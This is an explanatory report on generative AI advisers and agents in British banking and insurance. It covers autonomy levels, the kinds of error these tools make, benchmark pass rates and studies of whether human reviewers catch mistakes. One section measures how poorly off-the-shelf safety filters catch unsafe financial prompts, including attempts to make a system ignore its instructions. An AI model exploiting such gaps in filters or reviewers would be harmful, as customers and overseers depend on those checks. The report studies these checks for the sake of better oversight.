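# Human control of generative AI in banking and insurance, and who should pay for its errors

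## What do AI advisers in banking and insurance do, and where does the human decide?

Banks, insurers and their customers use generative AI to explain products, draft advice, sort insurance claims and, increasingly, move money. Generative AI is software that produces new text or other content in response to a request. The best-known kind is the large language model, which learns patterns from a vast body of text and uses them to write a reply piece by piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots that run on such models. Older banking programs, such as credit-scoring systems, do one defined job predictably. A language model can respond to almost any question, but it may answer the same question differently on two occasions and can give well-written but wrong replies.

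An AI agent is a generative AI system that can take actions as well as answer questions. Its developer connects the model to other software and gives it permissions, so it can log in to an account, fill in a form or send a payment. A customer might ask a chatbot which savings account pays the most interest, but could tell an agent to open that account and transfer the money.

The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each AI output or action before it takes effect. That person may be a trained employee who can see the client's file, or a customer deciding alone on a phone.

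The fullest recent account of these tools is Sheldon Mills's *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026), usually known as the Mills Review. Mills reported in July to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers. The review draws on 140 written submissions and a survey of 5,026 adults.

### Five settings

After an adviser meets a client, an AI assistant can turn the notes into a summary of the client's circumstances and draft a suitability letter, which explains why a recommendation fits the client's needs, means and tolerance for risk. The adviser may correct the draft before sending it. The adviser decides what to recommend and the client decides whether to follow it, so no money moves until both have decided.

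When a bank or insurer uses a customer chatbot, no employee reads its replies before they go out. Suppose a customer asks the bank's app about the charge for repaying a mortgage early. The chatbot answers at once, and the customer decides what to do next. Many customers will meet the technology this way. Customer support was the leading customer-facing use, at 74%, in a 2026 global survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which Mills cites.

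In underwriting, the decision whether to lend to or insure someone and on what terms, the AI reads the file and drafts a decision, which an underwriter accepts or changes. Mills gives the example of a system that recommends decisions on loans to small businesses while underwriters guide the unusual cases. A claims department can work the same way, with software proposing whether to pay and a claims handler deciding. In both cases, the customer takes no part until the answer arrives. Underwriters did not read every file before these systems either, because lenders already assess some loan applications automatically. Mills points out that putting a newer model into such a process does not change the human role.

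Many people ask a general-purpose chatbot instead of a financial firm. *From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) sorts such conversations by what the user wanted, with sample questions including "Best mortgage for me?" and "Should I refinance?" In these cases the customer makes the final decision with no employee involved, and the chatbot may have no information about the customer beyond what they thought to type.

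The last setting is an agent inside the customer's own account. Robinhood and Public, two American investment platforms, let customers connect agents of their choice, which trade according to criteria the customer has set. Robinhood also lets the agent spend on the customer's credit card. The customer decides once, in advance and in general terms, and may see an individual trade only after it has happened.

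Other agents have narrower powers. Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain in November 2026. It can renew car insurance, chase refunds and buy things online, Seers reported for Reuters in *UK financial watchdog delivers AI warning as Meta launches adapted Muse*. Unlike the American version, it cannot see bank balances, investments or mortgage details, so it gives no personalised financial guidance. Meta wants to connect Muse to British banks after speaking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs.

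### Which human, and with what protection

In three of these five settings, the customer decides. An underwriter and a borrower bring very different things to a decision, so "a human makes the final decision" describes more than one kind of safeguard.

Employees who use AI advisers usually know more about the decision than customers who do. An underwriter who has seen hundreds of files can tell when a figure looks odd, but someone choosing a pension for the first time has nothing to compare the answer with. Customers may have more time, since they can take a week over a mortgage while a claims handler may have a queue to clear, but the time doesn't help much if they have no means of checking the answer. The firm or its customer bears the loss when an employee approves a bad draft, whereas a customer who accepts a bad answer bears the loss at first, and whether they recover any of it depends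 on the law.

Liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for a loss. Redress means the ways a customer can get money back: a complaint to the firm, an ombudsman (an independent body that settles disputes without a court) or a lawsuit. A customer with a good claim may still have no practical way to get money back, since few people will sue over a few hundred pounds.

Regulated advice is a personal recommendation that only an authorised firm may give. The firm's duties include making sure the advice is suitable and keeping records, and the customer has access to redress. The regulatory perimeter separates the activities that a financial regulator supervises from those it does not. The United States and the European Union define theirs in their own statutes. In Britain the perimeter depends on the activity, not the type of company, and covers only what someone does "by way of business"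 (continuously and commercially). The FCA enforces the perimeter, but only the government and Parliament can change it.

*When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026), by the Gibraltar law firm Hassans, describes the British rules as a ladder. Financial education explains how things work, and guidance sets out a person's options without recommending one. Targeted support, which the FCA introduced in April 2026, lets firms suggest ready-made options to groups of customers in similar circumstances. Advice is the top rung. A chatbot can move from education to advice in one conversation. It can explain what a tax-free savings account is, list the choices and then, if the user presses, recommend one.

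Whether that last step counts as regulated advice is disputed. The FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving it. Gareth Fatchett, a solicitor who writes for financial advisers, thinks that conclusion deserves serious scrutiny (*Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, 2026). The FCA has no plan simply to widen its remit. Its chief data, information and intelligence officer, Jessica Rusu, said in October 2026 that it wanted to make the existing boundary clearer, according to COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice*. The FCA has been firmer about AI agents. In guidance summarised in The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, it warned that a business does not escape authorisation by calling itself a technology provider if its product makes payments, arranges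 credit or gives financial advice.

For now, the protection a customer has when given a statement about a pension can depend on who supplies it. If an authorised firm does, the statement may count as advice, so suitability rules apply and the customer can complain to an ombudsman. The FCA does not read the same statement from a general-purpose chatbot as advice.

### Five levels of autonomy

The five settings differ in who decides and in how much is left to decide. Mills offers a scale for the second, adapted from a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues. Each level is named after the role left to the human. In the table, the customer examples are the ones Mills gives when defining the levels, and the workplace examples come from his longer list of how firms might use AI at each stage.

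| Level | Human's role | Who does what | Example for a customer | Example inside a firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The human uses AI as a tool | AI summarises product terms or explains account features | An adviser has AI draft a suitability letter |
| 2 | Collaborator | Human and AI plan and act together | AI compares savings products while the user refines the search | An analyst and AI develop an investment case together |
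| 3 | Consultant | AI leads or recommends; the human guides and decides | AI builds a plan for switching accounts and asks for preferences | AI recommends small-business loan decisions; underwriters guide unusual cases |
| 4 | Approver | AI prepares or starts an action; the human authorises key steps | AI prepares an application or transfer for approval | AI drafts a report of suspicious activity; an analyst approves the filing |
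| 5 | Observer | AI acts within limits set in advance; the human monitors | AI carries out approved actions and logs them for review | AI resolves service requests from start to finish; staff review quality checks and complaints |

In the strict sense, "human in the loop" describes Level 4. At lower levels, the person still carries out the step or at least chooses it. At Level 5 nobody approves individual actions, so a firm that promises human approval of every decision has ruled out Level 5.

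The scale does not distinguish between employees and customers. An analyst who approves a suspicious-activity report and a saver who taps "confirm" on an account switch are both approvers at Level 4. But the analyst has done similar work before and has colleagues to ask, while the saver may be doing it for the first time. Anyone who uses the levels to judge safety also has to consider who is filling the role.

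Mills expects firms to automate tasks that are routine and easy to reverse, but to keep human approval for complex complaints, disputed transactions and suspected fraud, rather than move everything to Level 5. Most firms began at Levels 1 and 2, with software engineering further along. He also expects the upper levels to put the most strain on existing regulation. Firms and customers are moving up the scale partly because agents can work alone for longer. Mills cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the length of software tasks a leading model could finish about half the time, measured by how long they take a human, grew from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Those are programming tasks, and a 50% success rate would be far too low for paying bills, so the estimate is better evidence that agents are improving than that they are ready for banking.

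### How widely firms and customers use them

In the Cambridge survey that Mills cites, 81% of financial firms were at some stage of adopting AI in 2026, and 40% were at the more advanced stages of scaling it up or transforming the business around it. These figures include systems that generate no text, such as fraud detection. More than half of the respondents were piloting or deploying agents, which barely appeared in similar surveys two years earlier. Most of these agents had a limited job and a human overseeing them. AI is still better established in internal work, such as process automation and programming, than in anything customers see.

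Customers' use of AI is harder to measure because survey results depend heavily on the question asked. Yonder Consulting ran the Mills survey online in April 2026, with quotas for age, region, internet ability and other traits. Two-thirds of respondents used AI for some purpose. About 16% of all respondents, which Mills equates to some 9 million British adults, used it for their finances, mostly to get information or suggestions. Other British surveys have found much higher shares. TechRadar's *The AI advice gap*, an opinion piece by the founder of a financial company, cites 40% from Sky News and 55% from the research firm STRAT7.

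Bilal and colleagues examined actual conversations, so their results don't depend on what people remember or admit. They collected 1.5 million prompts that 6,304 people in the United States and India had sent to ChatGPT and Gemini between August and October 2025. Half of the American users had at least one conversation about financial services in those three months, as did 44.3% of the Indian users. The participants were paid volunteers who all used chatbots, and most were young, so the share of the whole population must be lower.

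Bilal and colleagues sorted the finance conversations by how much authority users handed over, and one conversation could fall into several groups. In the American sample, 63.5% of the conversations included a request for information and 58.6% a request for help in reaching a judgement, such as comparing two products or planning a way out of debt. Only 0.3% asked the AI to carry something out, and nearly all of those were narrow instructions about budgeting or tracking. Real requests for action were so rare that the team trained its classifier mostly on artificial examples, so the 0.3% figure is uncertain. The data are also more than a year old and predate the launch of Muse. Still, it is clear enough that in late 2025 people asked the AI for information or advice and then acted themselves.

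What people say they would accept points the same way. In the Mills survey 36% would use an AI that reviews their accounts and makes recommendations. The share falls to 30% for one that acts but asks permission each time, and to 20% for one that acts alone towards goals they have set. People reach for AI most when a decision is hard. Among those who had recently looked for debt advice, 45% used AI to help, against 34% for investing and 8% for car insurance. (The debt figure rests on about 2% of the sample, or roughly 100 people.)

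Mills writes in his summary that around 26% of adults trust general-purpose tools for financial advice. More precisely, 26% agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, while 36% disagreed. Among people who already use AI for their finances, 57% agreed. When Yonder surveyed people for Mills, only 40% knew that they would have no formal means of redress if a general-purpose chatbot's advice about money turned out badly.

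### The advice gap

The main argument for these tools is that most people have no adviser for AI to replace. About 9% of British adults receive regulated financial advice in a year. Hassans attributes this shortfall, known as the advice gap, to cost, because each step from education to advice adds both protection and expense. Not everyone in the other 91% needs an adviser, but Mills gives some sense of what people may lose by going without one. Around £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. Only 30% of adults hold life insurance, income protection or similar cover. Among adults with at least £10,000 to invest, 61% keep all or most of it in cash.

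An AI tool can ask about income, age and attitude to risk, and tailor its answer accordingly, at little or no charge. Some argue that it can be worth having even if it is worse than a good human adviser, because most users would realistically otherwise use a search engine, ask a relative or do nothing. Targeted support should narrow the gap a little, but its suggestions are for groups, whereas a chatbot responds to one person's details. Regulated firms complain that they face limits on personal help that an unregulated chatbot can offer freely.

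The argument is strong for tools that explain and compare products. It weakens as they move towards telling people what to do, because doing nothing is not always the worst outcome. Leaving savings in a poor account costs a little each year, while one bad pension transfer or debt decision can do damage that is hard to reverse. Debt advisers told Mills about clients who had first gone to a general-purpose AI service and received incorrect information, and the advisers then had to steer them back to a safer course. He does not say how many such cases there were, or how many people never needed to call a debt adviser because a chatbot had helped them.

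It is also uncertain whether the tools reach people who could never pay for advice, whom Hassans expects to rely on them most. So far, however, people in the Mills survey who use AI for their finances tend to be younger, in work and on higher incomes than those who don't, while those who see no benefit in it are generally older and poorer.

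## What mistakes do these tools make, and which can a person see?

AI advisers in finance make seven main kinds of mistake. They invent facts, misread the terms of a policy or product, get sums or tax rules wrong, apply another country's rules, leave out risks or fees, give advice that is sound in general but unsuitable for the client, and give different answers to the same question. A human approver helps only with mistakes he or she can notice, and some kinds are much easier to notice than others.

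### Seven kinds of mistake

The best-known mistakes are invented facts, often called hallucinations. When Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked five free AI tools for the best savings rates in 2026, ChatGPT named a product that does not exist. Some invented facts are about real companies. According to an investigation that TechRadar mentions, Claude told a beginner that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance was registered with the FCA, although Binance had been under orders since 2021 to stop regulated activity in Britain.

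A tool can also misread the right document. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) compared three models' readings of life insurance contracts. In one scenario, a policyholder wants to borrow against the policy's cash value soon after the first year. The contract has no clause about loans, so the correct answer was "not applicable". The most common mismatch in the test was answering "denied" instead in cases like this, which leads the policyholder to believe that the contract forbids something it doesn't mention.

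AI tools can get tax answers wrong by using the wrong calculation method or applying the wrong rule. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), models completing American tax returns were often a few dollars out because they multiplied income by the percentage for each tax band instead of using the official lookup table. They also made mistakes on the credits for children and low earners, which have complicated eligibility rules. A wrong rule can cost far more. One pension answer in a test by the British company Saturn would have exposed the saver to a tax charge of up to £17,500, according to Mint's *Trusting AI with your money is subject to market risks*.

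Sometimes the user makes the mistake and the tool fails to correct it. In September 2025 Which? asked six tools how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. The allowance was £20,000. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity noticed, but ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice on investing the full sum, as Laughlin describes in *Can you trust AI?*

The tools tend to give rules from the wrong country when users do not say where they live. When Which? asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions without mentioning Britain, ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look back over the previous 60 to 180 days, which is an American practice. British insurers generally ask about at least the last two to five years, so a traveller who followed the answer could fail to declare a condition that mattered.

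Omissions can do damage even when every sentence in the answer is true. In Saturn's test, one free model's advice was to pay the debts with the highest interest rates first. It did not mention that unpaid rent or council tax can have much worse consequences in Britain than a credit card balance. Answers can leave out fees too. When Which? asked about tax refunds in 2025, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to companies notorious for high charges alongside the tax authority's free tool.

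One mistake is unsuitable advice, which would be reasonable for a different client. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave GPT-4o and three GPT-5.4 models the profiles of 1,000 invented clients and a menu of 20 investments, and worked out which facts about a client best predicted the recommended portfolio. In most of the models, the client's own statement of how much risk they would accept carried 57% to 88% of the weight. Age and the time until the client needed the money came a distant second, and income counted for little. The full GPT-5.4 model spread the weight more evenly. Ross and Lo do not claim to know the right portfolio for each client, but they argue that advice based mainly on one of these facts can't be right, because suitability rules require an adviser to consider them all.

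The last kind of mistake is inconsistency. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, asked seven models what share of savings 800 real American households should hold in stocks. Repeating an identical request changed the recommended share by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points on average. In a national survey panel, 41% of households gave a different answer about their appetite for risk when asked again two years later. Giving the models the new answer, with every other fact unchanged, moved the recommended share by 24 to 35 points for those households. Some of those people had truly changed their minds, since the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews. But people's answers also changed in a six-month retest with no crisis, and the advice moved with them by 11 to 18 points on average.

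### How often the tools go wrong

The largest recent test of everyday money questions is Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026). In July an experienced paraplanner, who prepares the research behind an adviser's recommendations, put each of 121 questions to 18 models five times. An answer passed only if it contained every figure, deadline, rule and warning that a qualified adviser would consider essential. Across the 17 models still in service, 43% of answers passed. The pass rate was 54% on the easiest questions and 12% on hard ones, which combined several tax rules with precise figures. Free models passed 37% of the time and paid ones about 51%. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 61% of the time.

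The headline claim that chatbots were "wrong 57% of the time" overstates the result. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that 18.4% of the failures lacked a required figure, limit or deadline, and another 37.1% were incomplete in some other way. Invented rules made up 6.1% of the failures and outdated guidance 2.3%. If each failed answer has one label, about 43 of every 100 answers passed, 32 left something out and three or four contained an invented rule. Saturn, which marked the answers, sells AI software to financial advisers, so it gains when general-purpose chatbots look unreliable. It used a checklist and did not compare the chatbots with human advisers answering the same questions, and a busy adviser might not pass every time either.

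Which? used a gentler scale in its 2026 test. It put 15 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, and its experts marked each answer out of 20 on five criteria. Average marks for accuracy ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. These percentages are not the share of answers that were right. Google objected that 15 questions are too few, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave different results in its own tests with search switched on. Google's objection has some force, because Perplexity shared the lowest overall mark in 2026 after coming top in the 2025 test, with 71% across 40 questions on money, law, health and travel, according to the Which? press release.

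Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), researchers at MIT and Stanford, make the best case for AI advice in *AI Financial Advice*. They asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for help with saving and investing, sent these to GPT-5.2, and simulated what would happen to people who followed the advice for life. Most would end up closer to what economists recommend than they are now, with larger savings and more money in diversified funds. The results were similar with GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3 Flash. But after a job loss, the model recommended deep spending cuts even to people with enough savings to avoid them. It also recommended more stocks to men than to women who made otherwise identical requests, which accounted for a third of the gap between men's and women's recommended stock shares.

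Saturn's result is compatible with this one, because a chatbot can point most people towards saving more and spreading their investments while leaving out the deadline or tax limit that a particular decision depends on. The advice also depends on how much the person tells the chatbot. Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that one typical request in the MIT and Stanford survey asked where to invest $50 plus $25 a month, without mentioning debts, income or age. Requests that set out the person's finances in full got better advice on spending and saving.

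Comparisons with human professionals are rarer, and the clearest comes from insurance. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 3,780 car, property and health claims. The models decided correctly whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%. Four claims experts, who worked through about a tenth of the case families, were right about 97% of the time on the decision and 96% on the amount. An AI wrote the claim files according to experts' rules, so they may be tidier than real ones.

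For investment advice, Bakshi and colleagues cite a study by Rumpf and others in which one model reacted about three times as strongly to a client's declared risk tolerance as human advisers did. TechRadar mentions that chatbots missed the emotional and personal side of five scenarios in a comparison with certified financial planners, but does not name the study. Exam results are a poor substitute for such comparisons. PLANADVISER's *Popular AI Chatbots Struggle With Estate Planning, but Pass CFA Exams* covers two studies. In one, AI passed the exam for professional investment analysts, and in the other, four free chatbots gave misleading answers to common questions about estate planning.

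Newer models have done better on tax. In mid-2025 the best model in *TaxCalcBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed about a third of fairly simple returns correctly. On Vals AI's *TaxEval v2* (2026), a test of tax questions, the leader in September 2026 scored 80%. Claude Fable 5.1, which is newer than any model Saturn tested, leads Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* with an average of 78% on 193 harder tasks. The three tests differ, so their scores do not show how much models have improved. Scores also depend on the answer key. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) rechecked 300 reference answers in another tax test and changed 27 of them, enough to move a model's score by up to nine points.

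A model with a good average score may still give different answers to the same question. *TaxBench*, from the tax company Rivet, reports that GPT-5.5 answers 79% of tax-knowledge questions correctly on one try, and estimates that it would answer only 31% correctly on all five of five tries. The estimate is 79% multiplied by itself five times, which assumes that each try is independent. Real consistency is probably better than 31%, because a model that can apply a rule correctly will usually do so every time.

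### What a reviewer needs in order to notice

| Mistake | What reveals it | Who has that |
|---|---|---|
| A sum that does not add up | The answer itself and a calculator | Anyone |
| An invented fact | An official register, rulebook or product page | Anyone who looks it up |
| A misread policy term | The full contract | The insurer; the customer may have to find a copy |
| A wrong or outdated tax rule | The tax authority's current rules | Anyone who looks them up |
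| A rule from another country | Sometimes a dollar sign; otherwise the local rule | An employee in that market, more often than a customer |
| An omitted risk or fee | A list of what a complete answer contains | A trained adviser; few customers |
| Unsuitable advice | The client's circumstances and plans | The client, and the firm if it has asked |
| An unstable answer | A second answer to the same question | Anyone who asks again |

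Very few of these mistakes can be seen just by reading the answer. Saturn found that wrong answers sounded as fluent and authoritative as right ones, and that the models rarely signalled doubt. A link to a source helps only if the reviewer opens it and the source is reliable. Which? found answers that relied on Reddit threads, a YouTube video promoting shares and an Instagram clip. Looking up a rule is still manageable, because the reviewer has a particular claim to check.

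An omission gives the reviewer no claim to check. Every sentence in the debt answer could be true, and a more careful reading still wouldn't reveal the missing rent arrears. Saturn's paraplanner could mark answers as incomplete because Saturn had decided in advance what a complete answer must include. Customers who ask a chatbot which debt to pay first usually ask because they don't know what the answer should include. An employee may know, but is more likely to use that knowledge when writing an answer than when reading one that already looks finished. When the AI works from long documents, the reviewer may have to read them too. The University of St. Gallen's *New benchmark shows AI understands finance* describes a test on 480 company reports in which models interpreted information well but often failed to find it.

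Unsuitable advice is even harder to spot, because the missing fact concerns the client and may not appear in any document. A chatbot working from what the user typed, or a bank employee working from the file, will miss that the client plans to move abroad next year unless someone asks. Checking individual answers doesn't help much either. Ross and Lo point out that each recommendation can look sensible alone, and over-reliance on one fact shows up only when many clients are compared. Bakshi and colleagues note that a single client cannot see that ticking the next box on the risk question would have moved their allocation by 20 points.

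Asking the client a follow-up question worked better than warning the model. When Bakshi and colleagues told the models that risk answers are unreliable, the advice became steadier in some models, but clients unwilling to take any risk were told to hold 22% in stocks instead of 4%. They also tested a single follow-up question. When the client corrected the first answer, the average swing in the advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9, and when the client confirmed a real change, the advice still changed accordingly. The client's replies were scripted, and real clients may answer less clearly.

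A correct result can also hide a mistake. In *InsClaimBench*, the best model judged about 95% of individual rules correctly but got every rule right in only 37% of cases. Some payouts were correct despite an error in an earlier step. A claims handler who checks only the final figure would approve them, and the same error could produce a wrong payout on another claim.

### How financial firms classify the risks

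Firms also put automatic filters between the model and the user. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, examined how well these work in finance. The team, mostly at the financial data company Bloomberg, drew up 14 categories of risky content for investment managers, brokers and their technology suppliers. Some are familiar from any chatbot, such as offensive language, discrimination and attempts to trick the system into ignoring its instructions. Others exist because of financial law or professional duties:

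- revealing confidential business information or a client's personal data;
- recommending that someone buy or sell an investment, or use a particular broker, which the authors call a failure of impartiality;
- helping with insider trading, market manipulation or bribery;
- building an answer on an untrue premise.

Two further categories cover the rules of a particular country and of a particular product.

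The team then tested four publicly available filters, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3, AEGIS and ShieldGemma, on material from exercises where people tried to make financial question-answering systems misbehave. With their standard settings, the filters caught 7% to 22% of the unsafe questions and 1% to 12% of the unsafe answers. Adding the financial categories to the filters' instructions barely helped most of them. ShieldGemma improved most, catching 35% of the unsafe questions and 25% of the unsafe answers, but it then also flagged a third of 649 ordinary business questions. These are 2025 results for free filters, and a bank may have built or bought better ones since.

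General filters miss these risks because their developers trained them to recognise violence, hate, sexual content and crime, which often show in the wording. The question "Should I buy SPY today?", about a fund that tracks the American stock market, contains nothing offensive, and almost none of the filters flagged it. But a broker who answers it may be giving a recommendation that has to meet legal standards. The general safety scheme behind Llama Guard 3 allows specialised advice if it comes with a disclaimer, but a disclaimer may not satisfy the rules that apply to financial firms.

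Even a filter that caught everything in the Bloomberg scheme would miss most of the seven mistakes. Gehrmann and colleagues deliberately focused on harmful content and left out ordinary quality problems such as unreliability. They also considered only risks visible in the text. For example, an answer might recommend a sensible share fund to someone who needs the money for a house deposit next spring. Nothing in the wording is false or improper, so a filter that checks only the text, without information about the customer's plans, would miss the mistake.

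## Does a human reviewer catch the mistakes?

Reviewers catch some mistakes, and in one careful trial they caught most. They do best when they can quickly check a claim against a document, or when they know something about the case that the model doesn't. They do worst when an answer looks complete but leaves something out. Few experiments have tested how well bank or insurance staff review a language model's drafts, so the evidence comes mostly from courts, hospitals and software work, and from older credit models that produce a score instead of text.

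When researchers report that human review helped, they may mean that people with AI did better than people without it, that they did better than the AI alone, or that they caught the AI's errors. One of these can be true without the others. For example, staff who accept every suggestion from a good model will do better than colleagues working without it, but they won't catch any mistakes. A bank that wants to know whether its approver adds anything needs to compare the approver working with the AI to the AI alone, and to count how many errors the approver stops.

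### Checking a language model's work

The closest test of the arrangement financial firms use comes from debt cases in Los Angeles. When a debtor doesn't answer a lawsuit, the company that owns the debt can ask for a default judgment, and court staff check whether the company's papers meet the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to help with this check. It reads the file, which averages about 55 pages, and recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" on each of seven requirements. It shows each recommendation next to the passage it relied on, copied from the original papers. The team trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant, and gave each student 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case.

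Averaged across the seven requirements, students with the assistant were correct 5.3 percentage points more often than students without it, and worked about a quarter faster. The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven, so much of the gain came from following it. Students who used it were also more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven, but only by one to three points, which is too little to be sure of. They caught most of its mistakes, but accepted a few on questions that unaided students got right. The biggest difference between the two groups of students came in 18 reviews where the creditor was asking for more than its original claim allowed. Students rejected 17 of these requests with the assistant and 11 without it. Where a defect should have stopped the judgment altogether, assisted students caught 9 of 11 and unaided students caught 8.

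Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. His paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), concludes that people are unable to do the overseeing the policies ask of them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and compared each human-AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone. On average the pair did worse by 0.23 of a standard deviation, a modest but statistically significant gap. Pairs did better at creating content and at tasks where people outperform the AI, according to MIT Sloan, where Malone teaches. That makes sense, because a person who is weaker than the model overall will often be wrong when overruling it.

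Trials with doctors since then fit that account fairly well. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone performed strongly. In a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and did not necessarily beat GPT-4 alone. Reviews from 2026 conclude that doctors with a language model outperform doctors without one on several measures of diagnosis, though results vary widely and the risk of bias is substantial. There is now decent evidence that AI helps the person, but much less that the person improves on the AI. Green's conclusion looks too sweeping for work that a reviewer can check line by line against a file, but it has held up better for other work.

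In the software study *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents whose code sometimes contained defects with no visible symptoms. When they missed a defect, they had run tests and inspected the results but had not produced the evidence that would have exposed it, and sometimes they misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

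Office staff did no better with business data. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), marketing and sales professionals read plain-language explanations of an AI's analysis of marketing data. The researchers told them repeatedly that the AI often makes mistakes and asked them to look for some. They still frequently missed flaws serious enough to undermine a decision, including many that took no technical knowledge to recognise.

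People also let through mistakes that they could have found in a minute. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings that cited invented cases or passages, even though anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation. The number grew each year. The count doesn't give a catch rate because nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers removed before filing, and wider use of AI would raise it even if lawyers had become more careful.

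### Bankers and credit models

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest experiment with people from the industry, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. In the lending version, each borrowed 100 units of experimental money, saw it grow to 300 and decided how much to pay back. Then 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times, and were paid according to how one of the applicants they chose had behaved. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

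The professionals knew whether they had the fair AI or the generic one, and the researchers warned them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed the mark the AI gave for each characteristic, so they could see when a woman lost points for her sex. They still followed the generic AI as much as the fair one. Professionals without AI slightly favoured women. Those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians.

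The professionals often overruled the AI. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take a machine's advice "algorithm aversion." The professionals overruled the AI partly to suit their own preferences, but its bias still affected their choices. A bank that counted overrides as proof of careful review would have been misled.

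Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, ran a smaller test with 27 bankers at one of Germany's largest savings banks. Each banker judged ten personal loans as investments for customers, before and after seeing an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would default. The AI had predicted defaults correctly 73% of the time on past loans. The bankers had the final say, and each could earn ten euros for a correct recommendation. Their final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases and were three percentage points less accurate, a difference that could easily be chance. Their departures from the AI's recommendations therefore made the advice neither clearly better nor clearly worse, though with only 24 loans the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

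The best evidence for human judgement comes from trade credit, where a supplier lets business customers pay later. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with a company whose machine-learning model recommends a credit limit for each customer. They gave a randomly chosen half of 428 lenders a slider that moved the limit up or down within a set range, and asked them to use their expertise and private information. Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more for lenders with the slider than for the others.

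All of that improvement came from borrowers that were hard to see from outside, namely private companies with no public accounts and no social media presence. For public companies, and for private ones with a social media account, the extra discretion made no difference. Where lenders were competing for the same borrower, it made repayment worse, though the lenders with the slider also had a 68% larger increase in orders. They may have accepted more risk to win business. The control group could already depart from the model to some extent, so the trial compares more discretion with less, and it says little about removing people altogether. (Costello also sat on the company's advisory board.)

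Two later studies of lending agree with this one. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examined a small-business lender where loan officers make the final decision on each AI recommendation. The officers added more profit where decisions drew on soft information, meaning impressions and facts that don't fit on a form, and less where their own interests conflicted with the lender's. Tian Lu of Arizona State University found that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

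In car lending, by contrast, a randomised experiment described in *Rise of the Machines* found that loans underwritten by an algorithm made 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults than loans underwritten by people. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complicated ones. Mills expects firms to keep human approval for complex cases, which on this evidence is where underwriters are weakest.

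Whether the model or the loan officer judges a complex case better depends largely on why it is complex. The model has the advantage when there are many figures to weigh and they are all in the file, but the officer does when the deciding fact is something only the officer has heard. This is encouraging for catching unsuitable advice, since an adviser who has met the client may know about a house deposit or a planned move abroad. But all of these lending experiments used models that predict repayment, and we can only guess that the results apply to text written by a chatbot.

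### Why reviewers miss mistakes

The usual explanation for missed errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. But a reviewer who misses an error may not have known better, so researchers need a stricter measure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of medical pathology, counts the cases in which someone judged correctly, then switched to a wrong answer from the machine. A randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium*, found that biased AI recommendations lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy, and that visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias varies in strength with the task, the design of the screen and who has to answer for the result, and the Joint Research Centre's professionals show that it isn't universal.

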